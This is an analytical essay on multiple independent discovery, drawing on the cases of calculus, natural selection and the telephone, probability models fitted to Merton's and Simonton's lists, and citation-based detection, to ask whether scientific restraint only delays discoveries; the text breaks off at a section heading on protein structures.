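# Multiple independent discovery, and whether scientific restraint only delays the inevitable

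## What multiple discovery is, and three famous cases

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. They may do so within days of each other, or one may unknowingly repeat what another found decades before. The textbook examples are calculus, the theory of evolution by natural selection, and the telephone. Scholars have long collected others, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150.

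Multiple discovery matters outside the history of science because of an inference people draw from it. If discoveries come once the knowledge they depend on is in place, and several people are usually close to making them, then nobody can prevent a discovery by declining to make it. Holding back from a dangerous discovery, such as a new weapon, a pathogen or a powerful AI system, would only delay it. Some people go further and conclude that the delay is not worthwhile.

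Much of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used "multiple" as shorthand for an independent multiple discovery. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team has made. We can't be sure, because people who learn that someone has beaten them to a result often drop the work and leave no trace of it. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that singletons are the odd cases and that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was the English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish, many of whose results remained unknown after his death until others rediscovered them.

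The preconditions of a discovery are the knowledge, tools, money and attention needed to make it. Merton stressed accumulated knowledge and tools, along with the attention of "an appreciable number of investigators", who may turn to a problem because society needs an answer or because the science itself has reached that point. Restraint is a choice not to pursue, publish or build something, made by people who could do so but judge it hazardous. The delay that restraint produces is how much later the discovery arrives than it would have otherwise.

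### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call a discovery inevitable may mean that someone will make it eventually, that someone will make it soon, or that someone will make it even if a given team abstains, which is the claim of replaceability. Evidence for one of these claims can fail to support the others. A discovery could be certain to arrive within a thousand years but unlikely to arrive within fifty. Or one well-funded laboratory could be about to make a discovery that no other group is close to making, so that the discovery is coming soon but the laboratory is not replaceable. A claim of replaceability also needs a date, because a rival who would do the same thing forty years later is not a replacement in the sense that matters to someone deciding whether to publish this year.

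Merton's claim was more careful than the inference usually drawn from his work. He accepted that multiples make discoveries look inevitable, because if one scientist had not made the discovery, another would have, as the other in fact did. But he added that this holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. So nobody can say how many competent people must work on a given kind of problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton was arguing against funders who wanted to save money by supporting only one group per problem, and he warned that if they did, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

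His account of genius has a similar implication. He thought other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to do the work of one genius. If he was right, others can eventually replace a genius, but doing so may take a long time.

### Calculus

Isaac Newton had the decisive ideas of calculus in 1665 and 1666. He thought of quantities as flowing in time, called their rates of flow "fluxions", and worked out how to get from the quantities to the fluxions and back, which in modern terms is differentiation and integration. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reached his own version in Paris, in four manuscripts that he dated between 25 October and 11 November 1675 and that introduce the symbol d and the integral sign mathematicians still use. He worked with sums and differences of infinitely small quantities.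 The historian of mathematics Eberhard Knobloch regards the two versions as fundamentally different and, in *Originalität, Priorität und Reputation* (2016), dates Leibniz's inventions to about ten years after Newton's.

Whether this counts as one discovery made twice therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. It is a multiple if described as "a general method for tangents and areas" but a singleton if described as "the differential notation". Almost every case has this problem, and looser descriptions produce more multiples.

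Newton and Leibniz worked independently of each other, but both drew on the same small literature by older mathematicians. John Wallis's *Arithmetica infinitorum* of 1656, which uses infinite series to find areas, was a starting point for Newton, and Probst (2018), in *The Relation between Leibniz and Wallis*, counts seventeen references to its methods in Leibniz's Paris manuscripts. When Leibniz visited London in early 1673, the mathematician John Pell pointed him to books by Nicolaus Mercator and Isaac Barrow, according to the encyclopedia entry *Leibniz*. Barrow, who held the Cambridge chair before Newton, gave a geometrical proof in his lectures of 1670 that finding tangents and finding areas are inverse problems. Leibniz owned the book and wrote down an equivalent theorem in August 1673, but it is unclear from his papers whether he took it from Barrow.

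Newton and Leibniz also had correspondents in common. They did not meet on either of Leibniz's visits to London, but Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, passed letters between them, and John Collins, who collected mathematical news there, held some of Newton's papers. The dispute began with these contacts. In 1676 Newton wrote two letters for Leibniz, and that October Collins let Leibniz read Newton's tract *De analysi*, which Newton had sent to Collins in 1669. The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Fatio de Duillier, a member of Newton's circle, publicly raised the suspicion in 1699 that Leibniz had plagiarized Newton. Newton later argued, in a draft that the Newton Project has transcribed, that hints in his letters of 1672 and 1676 would have been enough for Leibniz to find the method.

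The dates are evidence against this. Leibniz saw the letter of 1672 only in October 1676, and the letters of 1676 reached him in August of that year and in July 1677, all well after his manuscripts of autumn 1675. His notes also aren't what one would expect from a plagiarist. *The Newton Leibniz Priority Dispute* records thirteen pages of notes on series from *De analysi* and none on the calculus, and Knobloch's explanation is that the passages on infinitesimals offered Leibniz nothing new. Some older writers suspected an earlier leak through Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a German mathematician who came to Paris from England in 1675, but Leibniz's notebooks show that he was working towards the calculus through sums and differences from 1673 on. One complaint remains, which concerns credit rather than independence. *The Birth of Calculus* (2012), though it takes Leibniz's side, quotes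 Newton's biographer Richard Westfall's judgement that Leibniz should have mentioned in 1684 what he knew of Newton's progress.

The publication dates matter more than the quarrel for the question of delay. Newton's *De analysi* stayed in manuscript until 1711, and his longer treatise of 1670–71 came out in 1736, after his death. Leibniz published the differential calculus in October 1684 and the integral calculus from 1686. Newton's idea thus stayed in his papers for nine or ten years before anyone else had it, and for eighteen or nineteen before anyone published an equivalent. Leibniz also waited nine years to publish, and Merz (1906), a historian of European thought, suspected that he did so only because Tschirnhaus's writings were approaching the same subject. Newton's notation first appeared in print in 1693, in a book by Wallis, who felt that Leibniz's publications were overshadowing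 Newton. Without Leibniz, the public might have waited much longer for the calculus.

### Natural selection

Charles Darwin worked out natural selection in the autumn of 1838, after reading Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Individuals of a species vary, and more are born than can survive. Those whose variations suit their circumstances leave more offspring, so the species changes over many generations. Darwin wrote a short sketch in 1842 and an essay of more than two hundred pages in 1844, and left his wife instructions to have the essay published if he died. He showed it to a few friends but did not publish it.

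In February 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist who made his living by collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, had the same idea during a fever. He too had been thinking of Malthus. He sent Darwin an essay describing the idea, and Darwin was dismayed when he received it that June. The geologist Charles Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged for the Linnean Society in London to hear extracts from Darwin's manuscripts together with Wallace's essay on 1 July 1858. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859.

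Wallace had not seen Darwin's essay of 1844, and nobody seriously doubts that he found natural selection himself. But the two shared many influences besides Malthus. Both had read Lyell's geology and collected in the tropics, Wallace knew Darwin's published account of his voyage on the *Beagle*, and they wrote to each other. A few writers have claimed that Darwin received Wallace's essay earlier than he admitted and borrowed from it an account of how species diverge. Darwin's essay of 1844 already contains natural selection, so the claim does not extend to that idea. Historians also disagree about how closely the two theories match, since Darwin relied heavily on the analogy with animal breeding and Wallace argued that domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones.

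Just under twenty years separated Darwin's insight from Wallace's. But Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, had already stated the principle of natural selection in 1831, in an appendix to a book on growing timber for warships, and almost nobody noticed. Merton observed that scientists often overlook a published result, which then has no effect until someone rediscovers it.

Neither Newton nor Darwin was practising restraint as defined above, since neither seems to have held back mainly because he thought others would do harm with the result. Newton was secretive by habit and disliked controversy. Historians still argue about Darwin, some stressing his fear of the reception and others his wish for more evidence. Their cases are still useful because the effect on everyone else was much the same as that of restraint. Each man kept his idea out of print, and the world got it when someone else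 found it.

### The telephone

On 14 February 1876 a lawyer for Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent application for a device to transmit sounds by telegraph. On the same day a lawyer for Elisha Gray, an electrical inventor in Chicago, filed a caveat, a notice that Gray was working on an invention and expected to patent it. Gray's caveat described the transmission of speech. The patent office granted Bell's patent on 7 March, and three days later Bell sent his assistant an intelligible sentence over a wire.

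Here the gap was a matter of hours, and the preconditions are clear. Telegraph companies wanted to send several messages along one wire at once and would pay whoever found a way. Bell and Gray were both trying to do it with musical tones of different pitch. Transmitting the voice was a natural extension of that work, and the German inventor Philipp Reis had already shown in the 1860s that a wire could carry musical sounds.

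The independence of Bell and Gray is less clear than that of Newton and Leibniz. Bell succeeded in March with an apparatus that used a wire dipping into a conducting liquid, an arrangement that Gray's caveat described. Zenas Wilber, the patent examiner, swore in 1886 that he had shown Bell the caveat. Bell denied it, and Wilber had contradicted himself in earlier statements. The Supreme Court upheld Bell's patents in 1888. Even if the worst accusation against Bell were true, Gray would still have reached the idea without him, which is enough to make Bell replaceable. Had Bell given up in January 1876, the telephone would probably have been delayed by less than a year.

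In *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research on innovation, Clancy cites all three cases and points out their weakness as evidence. They show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens. People who compile such examples look only for ideas that more than one person had, and would leave out an idea that sat in an unpublished manuscript for two centuries without occurring to anyone else.

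### The rediscovery rate

The difference between hours for the telephone and two decades for natural selection calls for a number. Call r the rediscovery rate: the chance, in any one year, that someone else makes a discovery that its first maker has not made public. Suppose for simplicity that r stays constant. The chance that nobody makes the discovery in the first year is 1 − r. The chance that nobody makes it in either of the first two years is (1 − r) × (1 − r), and after t years it is

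(1 − r)^t.

For any r above zero, this shrinks towards zero as t grows. Rediscovery is therefore certain eventually, but we can't infer from this when it will happen. The average wait is 1/r years. The figures below follow from the formula.

| Rediscovery rate (r) | Chance that nobody has found it after 10 years | After 50 years | Years until the odds reach even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 0.1% | practically zero | 1 |
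| 10% a year | 35% | 0.5% | 6.6 |
| 1% a year | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.1% a year | 99% | 95% | 693 |

It is correct to say "it is inevitable" about every row, but the top and bottom rows are very different situations for someone deciding whether to hold back a result.

We can learn little about the rate from a single historical case. If a second person takes ten years to find an idea, as Leibniz roughly did, the 95 per cent range for r runs from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 3 a year. Rates estimated from famous cases will also be too high, because those cases are famous for having been repeated. Better estimates need counts across whole fields.

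The rate also depends on how many teams are working. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 5 per cent chance of solving a problem in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent, and the average wait is two and a half years. If one team abstains, the chance falls to 37 per cent and the wait lengthens by about two and a half months. This replaceability gives a single team good reason to doubt that its abstention matters much. But if eight of the ten abstain, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent and the average wait is more than ten years. Each team can therefore be right that its own abstention would make little difference, even though abstention by most of them would make a large one. Merton's warning about funders was of this kind.

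Clancy names two assumptions in this sort of arithmetic that may well be wrong. One is that a single rate fits all ideas, when important ones may attract far more attention. The other is that the rate stays constant. It may rise as knowledge fills in around a gap, or fall as the field moves on to other things. If it falls too fast, the discovery is no longer inevitable. For example, if the rate starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance that nobody ever makes the discovery is about 81 per cent.

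The rate can also rise suddenly when people learn that the thing can be done. This proof of possibility helps others even when the method stays secret, because they no longer have to wonder whether the search is hopeless. In his second letter of 1676, Newton told Leibniz that he had a foundation for his procedures on maxima and minima but preferred to hide it, and he gave it as an anagram, a string of counted letters. The solution, which he printed in his *Principia* in 1687 and repeated to Leibniz in a letter of 1693, was to find the fluxions from an equation in flowing quantities, and the reverse. Knobloch judges that Leibniz could have learned nothing useful from the anagram, or even from the sentence in plain words. Leibniz already had his own method, but a mathematician without one would at least have learned that a general method existed.

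Darwin did something similar in May 1857, when he wrote to Wallace that he had been working for twenty years on how species and varieties differ, but did not explain his answer. Wallace had been working on the same problem for more than a decade, so the hint probably changed little, though it might have mattered much more if fewer people had already been searching. The rate of independent discovery can be far lower for a secret nobody suspects exists than for one whose owner has hinted at it.

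## Lists of multiple discoveries and the probability models fitted to them

Scholars who wanted to generalise about rediscovery collected many cases. Merton counted the historian Macaulay, the philosopher Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among the people who had noticed multiple discoveries and drawn conclusions from them, and he found ingredients of the idea in Francis Bacon, some 350 years before his own paper. These writers kept restating the idea without developing it. Merton took the fact that the theory was itself a multiple discovery as a small confirmation of it.

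The modern discussion begins with *The Superorganic*, a 1917 essay by the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber. Kroeber thought that culture develops along its own course, which individuals carry forward but do not steer, and he used simultaneous inventions as evidence. One of his cases was Gregor Mendel, who published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866 to little effect. Three botanists reported the same regularities in 1900, within months of one another. Kroeber took this to mean that biology was ready for the discovery in 1900 but not before, so it hardly mattered who made it.

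Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, turned such examples into a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made at about the same time. They argued that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, though nobody can predict the next one. The anthropologist Leslie White made the point more bluntly in 1949, in a passage quoted by Simonton (2004) in *Creativity in Science*. He asked whether it takes great intelligence to put a boat and an engine together, and answered that an ape could do it.

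Merton's own list, published in 1961, has 264 cases from 1600 to 1950. The psychologist Simonton later assembled 1,434 cases going back to 1350, after a decade of searching by hand, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). All these compilers worked in much the same way, going through histories, biographies and priority disputes and noting each discovery with more than one claimant.

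### What Merton claimed

Merton knew that a list of 264 multiples fell well short of supporting his claim that all discoveries are "in principle multiples." He also needed a reason to think that singletons would have been multiples. Besides citing cases like that of Cavendish, he argued that scientists worry so much about priority because they expect someone else to get there first. On this view, others would have made the singleton discoveries too if the first publication had not stopped them. The historian of science John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

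Scientists' worries about being overtaken are evidence that they believe they have rivals, and in crowded fields they have good grounds for believing it. But these worries are a poor measure of how often scientists would be overtaken. The anxious letters that sociologists study also leave out people working on problems nobody else has thought of, who have no reason to hurry.

Merton also based his account of genius partly on the lists. He argued that one great scientist does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, and noted that people of undeniable genius were involved in a great many multiples. If no one else could have made their discoveries, most of those discoveries should be singletons. This is a fair observation, but historians have searched the papers of famous scientists far more thoroughly than those of obscure ones, and would find more duplicates of the famous scientists'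 discoveries for that reason alone.

Merton also argued that the additional discoverers in a multiple are not superfluous, though people still infer that they are. They would be if a discovery only had to be made to become part of science. But a published result can go unnoticed, as Patrick Matthew's did, and one that several people announce is more likely to be heard. Merton compared this with redundancy in a communication system, where repeating a signal protects it against noise. Removing one of three discoverers therefore lowers the chance that anyone takes up the idea promptly, even if the other two publish. A scientist who withholds a hazardous result that rivals are about to publish may still slow its spread a little.

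### What the lists leave out

Clancy's objection to the famous cases also applies to the long lists, since they omit singletons. A list of 264 multiples over three and a half centuries would be a large share of the total if scientists had made 600 discoveries in that time, but a negligible share if they had made 100,000. The lists also omit nulltons, which are discoveries that were possible at a given time but that nobody made. Nulltons matter most for the question of inevitability, since a single one is a counterexample, but nobody can list them.

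Another objection is that discoveries listed as the same may have been different. In a 1959 essay, the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn examined the conservation of energy, a standard entry in the lists. He found a dozen people who had grasped some part of it between about 1830 and 1850. Some had measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, some were generally convinced that the forces of nature convert into one another, and some were engineers concerned with the efficiency of engines. Their findings look like a single discovery only in hindsight. Kuhn concluded that they had almost simultaneously produced a set of elements from which others soon put the theory together.

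The economist Jacob Schmookler complained similarly in 1966 that compilers of lists of inventions tended to give a single name to a class of different devices and then count everyone who had built one of them. Another economist, Don Patinkin, proposed a stricter test in 1983: a scientist should count as a discoverer only if the idea was the central message of the work, rather than a remark that later readers recognised as important. Patinkin was interested in claims that other economists had anticipated Keynes, and his test would remove many forerunners from the lists.

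The sociologist Augustine Brannigan went furthest, in a 1981 book. Wilson (2017), in *Science's Imagined Pasts*, summarises his view that "discovery" is an honorific label that scientists award after the event to justify what they are doing now. His central example was the rediscovery of Mendel, which Kroeber had also used. Brannigan argued that nobody had forgotten Mendel's work, since researchers on hybridisation cited it widely. Mendel saw hybridisation as an alternative to evolution. The biologists who took up his paper in 1900 disagreed about whether evolution proceeds by small steps or sudden leaps, and William Bateson and others used it to argue for leaps. Cell biology had also changed by then, which gave the results a meaning that Mendel could not have intended. If Brannigan is right, the biologists of 1900 made a new discovery and attached Mendel's 1866 paper to it, rather than making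 the same discovery again.

As with calculus, the verdict can depend on how loosely one describes the discovery. Simonton retells an informal experiment by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. At eight lunches, Simon asked an applied mathematician for a smooth function that was exponential at large values and linear at small ones. Five of the eight found one within minutes, unaware that it was Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body, part of the work for which Planck won a Nobel Prize. This is good evidence that the formula was easy to find for anyone who had the data and the question. But Simon had supplied the question, and Planck also explained the formula by supposing that energy comes in discrete amounts, which the mathematicians did not have to do.

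These objections weaken the lists as history, but they matter less in decisions about hazardous work, where a loose description is often the right one. Two steamboats of different design both carry freight upriver, and a physicist who keeps one weapon design secret achieves little if a rival's different design can destroy the same city. Kuhn's point has more force here, because a researcher can have some elements of a theory without having anything that works.

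### The Poisson model

Nobody can reliably count singletons and nulltons, so some researchers tried to infer their numbers from the multiples. If discoveries follow a known probability distribution, the numbers made twice, three times and four times indicate how many are made once or never.

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed the Poisson distribution as a model of multiple discovery. He compared scientists to a thousand blindfolded people who each reach up into a tree with a thousand apples and grasp one at random. The apples represent possible discoveries, and some end up in one hand, some in several and some in none.

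Each picker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of grasping a particular apple, and so a 0.999 chance of missing it. The chance that all thousand miss it is 0.999^1000, or 0.368. The chance that exactly one picker gets it is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^999, also 0.368, because any one of the thousand could succeed while the other 999 miss. The same reasoning gives 18 per cent for exactly two pickers, 6 per cent for three, and about 2 per cent for four or more.

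When there are many searchers and each has a small chance of success, the result depends almost entirely on the product of the two numbers, which is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery. Call it μ. The chance that exactly k people make the discovery is then

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The share of nulltons, with k equal to zero, is e^(−μ). The formula assumes that the searchers work independently and that every possible discovery has the same μ.

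| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | More than one makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 94% |

In the row for a mean of 1, 63 per cent of the possible discoveries are made, and 42 per cent of those are multiples. Most scientists who make a discovery still share it, because each multiple has at least two discoverers. Of Price's thousand pickers, 368 hold an apple alone and 632 share one. So when a scientist makes a discovery, if the mean is 1, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one other person makes it too.

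Merton's account of genius fits the same arithmetic. Suppose that a possible discovery has a mean of 1, and that one exceptional scientist contributes half of it while hundreds of others contribute the rest. If the exceptional scientist gives up the problem, the mean drops to 0.5, and the chance that nobody makes the discovery rises from 37 to 61 per cent. Scientists working on the same problem thus differ in how replaceable they are.

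### Why Simonton saw chance and not destiny

Simonton examined the Poisson model in a 1978 paper and read it as evidence against determinism. If the state of knowledge made discoveries inevitable, there would be hardly any nulltons, the possible discoveries that nobody makes. The mean, μ, would then have to be large, about 4.6 to bring nulltons down to 1 per cent. But with a mean that large, triplets, discoveries made independently three times, would outnumber doublets, made twice, by about three to two. In the lists, doublets are by far the most common kind of multiple and triplets a distant second, which suggests a mean of around 1. With that mean, more than a third of the discoveries possible in a given period were not made in it. On this reading, multiples occur by chance, as shared birthdays do at a party.

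Simonton (2004) treats this view as one of four explanations of scientific creativity: logic, genius, chance and the zeitgeist, or spirit of the times. He regards chance and the zeitgeist as strikingly incompatible. He lists accidental discoveries, including X-rays, radioactivity, penicillin, Teflon and Velcro, and asks how society could have determined a pure accident.

Some accidental discoveries were still very likely to be made by someone. Many physicists were running cathode-ray tubes in 1895, and any of them might have noticed, as Wilhelm Röntgen did, that something was making a nearby screen glow. If Röntgen had missed it, someone else would probably have noticed soon afterwards. Penicillin required a particular mould to land on a bacterial culture in front of someone who would think it worth pursuing, and it could have been a long time before that happened again. Both discoveries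 involved chance, but they probably had very different values of μ.

A more serious difficulty is that Merton's idea of the forestalled multiple gives another explanation of the same figures. Suppose every possible discovery is certain to be made. Once the preconditions are in place, a new person makes the discovery about once a year on average, but everybody else stops when news of the first success reaches them, about seven months later. The number of additional discoverers before then is Poisson with a mean of about 0.57. There are no nulltons, but 57 per cent of discoveries are singletons, 32 per cent doublets and 9 per cent triplets. Doublets outnumber triplets by three and a half to one, as they do in Merton's list.

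Simonton's model and the forestalling model therefore predict the same distribution of multiples, which historians can count, but very different numbers of nulltons, which they can't. Under Simonton's model, a scientist who abstains may prevent the discovery for the whole period, while under the forestalling model the abstention only delays it by about a year. Simonton found something similar in 1986 when he simulated six versions of the chance model. He let the stock of possible discoveries run out, let scientists hear about one another's successes and failures, and let the probability of success vary. All the versions gave the same distribution of doublets, triplets and so on, but they produced different numbers of nulltons. The central inference of 1978 is therefore weak, because a good fit to the multiples is no evidence about how many discoveries never happened.

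### One mean does not fit Merton's list

The fit isn't especially good either. The usually quoted breakdown of Merton's 264 cases is 179 doublets, 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets, 6 quintuplets and 8 sextuplets. These add up to 261, but the three missing cases are too few to change what follows.

In a Poisson distribution the ratio of triplets to doublets is μ/3, that of quadruplets to triplets is μ/4, and so on. Each pair of neighbouring counts therefore gives its own estimate of μ:

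- triplets and doublets: 3 × 51/179 = 0.85
- quadruplets and triplets: 4 × 17/51 = 1.3
- quintuplets and quadruplets: 5 × 6/17 = 1.8
- sextuplets and quintuplets: 6 × 8/6 = 8

If one mean held for all discoveries, the four estimates should be roughly equal, but they rise. The last rests on only fourteen cases and could easily have come out at 3 or 4, but the first three rise too. The single mean that best fits the whole list is about 1.27. It predicts 163 doublets, 69 triplets, 22 quadruplets, between 5 and 6 quintuplets and one sextuplet, whereas Merton's list has eight sextuplets. By a standard test, a mismatch this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand lists. The forestalling model with a single mean does no better, since its estimates also rise, from 0.57 to 1.0, 1.4 and 6.7.

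The natural explanation is that μ differs from one discovery to another. Each of the four estimates, (k + 1) × P(k + 1)/P(k), is then the average μ among the discoveries that exactly k people made. The discoveries in Merton's list with two makers had an average μ of about 0.85, so it took a little luck for them to have two. Those with four makers had an average of 1.8. Some discoveries were much more likely to occur to people than others, because more people were working on the problem or because the last step was easier.

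Some of the rise may come from how the lists were compiled. A discovery with six claimants produces more quarrels and literature than one with two, so a compiler is more likely to come across it. If the chance of entering the list is proportional to the number of discoverers, the corrected estimates still rise, from 0.57 to 6.7, which happen to be the same values as in the forestalling model. A stronger bias towards conspicuous cases could flatten the estimates, but nobody knows how strong the bias was.

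Unequal means change what one should conclude from frequent multiples. If half of all possible discoveries are popular, with a mean of 1.9, and half are neglected, with a mean of 0.1, the overall average is still 1. But the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes (nulltons) is 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when all have the same mean, and the share made more than once rises from 26 to 29 per cent. The popular half produces 99 per cent of the multiples, so a list of multiples would reveal almost nothing about the neglected half, which supplies most of the nulltons.

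A person deciding whether to withhold a result needs to know the μ of that result, and the average μ across science is of little use to them. A hazardous idea that twenty laboratories are converging on might have a μ of 5 or more, so abstaining would have almost no chance of preventing its discovery. An idea that came from an odd combination of specialisms might have a μ of 0.1, which gives a 90 per cent chance that nobody else would find it in the period.

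In 1983 Brannigan and the sociologist Richard Wanner also reexamined the historical distributions, but emphasized communication. On their account, the number of people who duplicate a discovery should depend on how fast news of it travels, so the pattern of multiples should change as journals, postal services and conferences do. This explains why duplication stops better than a fixed Poisson mean does. But fast communication prevents later duplicate discoveries, so it tends to reduce the number of large multiples. To explain why Merton's list has too many of them, news would have to have travelled much more slowly in some fields and periods than in others, which again implies unequal means.

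### Counting multiples with citations

Li and colleagues tried to avoid hand-made lists altogether. They used a database of about 40 million journal articles and a measure called the disruption index, which researchers have used to identify breakthroughs. To calculate it for a given paper, one counts the later articles that cite the paper but none of its references, those that cite both, and those that cite the references but not the paper. The index is the first count minus the second, divided by the sum of all three. It runs from 1, when all of these later articles cite the paper but none of its references, to −1, when they all cite both.

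Li and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a paper has displaced its most-cited reference. For example, the 1953 paper by James Watson and Francis Crick on the structure of DNA scores 0.88, and its most-cited reference is a paper by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey that proposed an incorrect three-stranded structure. Li and colleagues treat papers that displace the same reference as independent solutions to the same problem, and hence as a multiple. They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference.

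The number of papers per group did not follow a Poisson distribution. Its distribution had a long tail, with large groups rare but far more common than a Poisson model predicts. Li and colleagues then found the same shape in Merton's list, in Simonton's and in 880 cases from a database of protein structures. They describe it with a power law, in which the number of cases is inversely proportional to a fixed power of the number of discoverers. The table compares the two models for Merton's list. The Poisson column comes from Price's thousand-apples model, and the power law is the one that matches the counts of doublets and triplets.

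| Independent discoverers | Merton's list | Poisson, mean of 1 | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 | undefined |
| 1 | unknown | 368 | about 1,500 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 6 |

The power law fits the sextuplets better than the Poisson model does, and the quadruplets and quintuplets slightly worse. The models differ more in their estimates of singletons. Under the Poisson model, multiples make up 42 per cent of all discoveries made at least once, compared with about 15 per cent under the power law. Both figures are extrapolated from the same list, and neither can be checked directly because the list contains no singletons. The estimated share of multiples therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve.

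Li and colleagues conclude that the long tail contradicts Merton's mathematics (they call the Poisson model his, though Price proposed it) but supports his main claim that discoveries arise from their historical context and are inevitable. The first half is sound and agrees with the worked example above, but the second doesn't follow. A citation database includes only papers that exist, so the data contain no nulltons, and we would expect a long tail if attention were very unequally distributed and many possible discoveries received almost none. Li and colleagues do allow that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how breakthroughs occur and also their timing, which is what matters for restraint.

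Their groups may also not be multiples in the usual sense. They show that a paper and its most-cited reference belong to the same one of 292 fields 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent for random pairs. But authors usually cite work in their own field, and "molecular biology" is a very broad description of a discovery. The papers in a group may not be independent either. One of their two showcase examples pairs Watson and Crick with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, who published X-ray evidence on DNA in the same issue of *Nature*. Those two papers were not independent, because Watson and Crick had seen unpublished results of Franklin's. The other example is better, since Alan Turing and Alonzo Church separately proved, by different methods, that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in logic.

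The index can give misleadingly low scores to simultaneous discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, examined prize-winning papers with very low scores and found that all ten of the most extreme cases involved simultaneous discoveries or discoveries that the same authors had spread over two papers. Suppose two teams make the same discovery and one team's paper cites the other's as a courtesy. Later authors who want to be fair cite both. Because the cited paper is among the citing paper's references, the index treats these later authors as still depending on older work, and the citing paper's score collapses.

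In November 1974, for instance, groups led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in the same journal issue and cited each other. Those citations lower their papers' scores from 0.085 and 0.80 to −0.11 and −0.64, among the lowest of all. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles acquire mass falls from 0.28 to −0.27 because he cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had found the same mechanism. Their paper, which did not cite him, scores 0.15. Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.2 would exclude all four papers, and so two of the best-documented multiples in modern physics. The excluded cases are not a random sample, because they are ones in which the discoverers acknowledged one another, so one can't assume that the distribution of the remaining cases has the right shape.

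Kim and colleagues propose a replacement that uses the whole citation network. A program learns two sets of coordinates for each paper, one near the work it builds on and one near the work that builds on it. The farther apart the two positions are, the more the paper changed direction. When two papers have nearly the same second set of coordinates, later scientists use them in the same way, which is a good hint that they report the same thing. In a large collection of physics papers, all the known simultaneous discoveries that Kim and colleagues could check were each other's nearest neighbours.

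Kim and colleagues then searched the collection for nearest neighbours published in the same year and found 18,417 candidate pairs. They read the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. Sixty-four were simultaneous discoveries by their definition, but 30 of these came from the same authors publishing one finding in several papers, which has no bearing on inevitability. In the other 34, the authors mentioned their counterparts' independent work, often in a note that they had recently learned of it.

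So fewer than half of the checked papers were independent multiples, even though the method had picked them for their similarity. Requiring both papers to appear in the same year also excludes every slower rediscovery, including that of calculus by Newton and Leibniz. A search for pairs will also separate discoveries made by three groups, such as the Higgs mechanism, which Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble also published in 1964. The method finds good candidates for study, but it cannot show how often discoveries are duplicated, because it starts with pairs. Estimating that requires starting with discoveries chosen for some other reason and then looking for duplicates of each.

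## How often discoveries are duplicated across whole fields

To measure how often discoveries are duplicated, researchers need a complete list of the discoveries in a field and period, including those that nobody duplicated. Such a list is hard to compile because someone has to decide when two results count as the same, and many second discoverers publish nothing. Researchers have partly overcome these problems by surveying scientists, using an archive where scientists deposit results before publication, and searching papers and patents for overlap. Clancy reviews most of these attempts.

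### What scientists report

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He asked whether anyone had ever "anticipated" them by publishing their result first, which scientists now call scooping. According to Clancy, 63 per cent had been scooped at least once and 16 per cent more than once.

The most useful figure for estimating a rate is the 1.2 per cent of respondents who said they had already lost their current project to a rival. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, and the risk is the same throughout, the chance of losing any given project is about 2.5 per cent.

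This figure is rough. The 1.2 per cent is probably too low, because anyone who had abandoned a project after a rival published would no longer have called it current. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as anticipation, and some may have included results that only partly overlapped with theirs. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. At 2.5 per cent per project, it would take about 40 projects for 63 per cent of scientists to have lost at least one, and by then about 26 per cent should have lost more than one. That is more than reported, and the gap would be wider if some scientists faced higher risks than others. Perhaps respondents forgot some of their losses, or moved to less competitive problems after the first.

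### Protein structures

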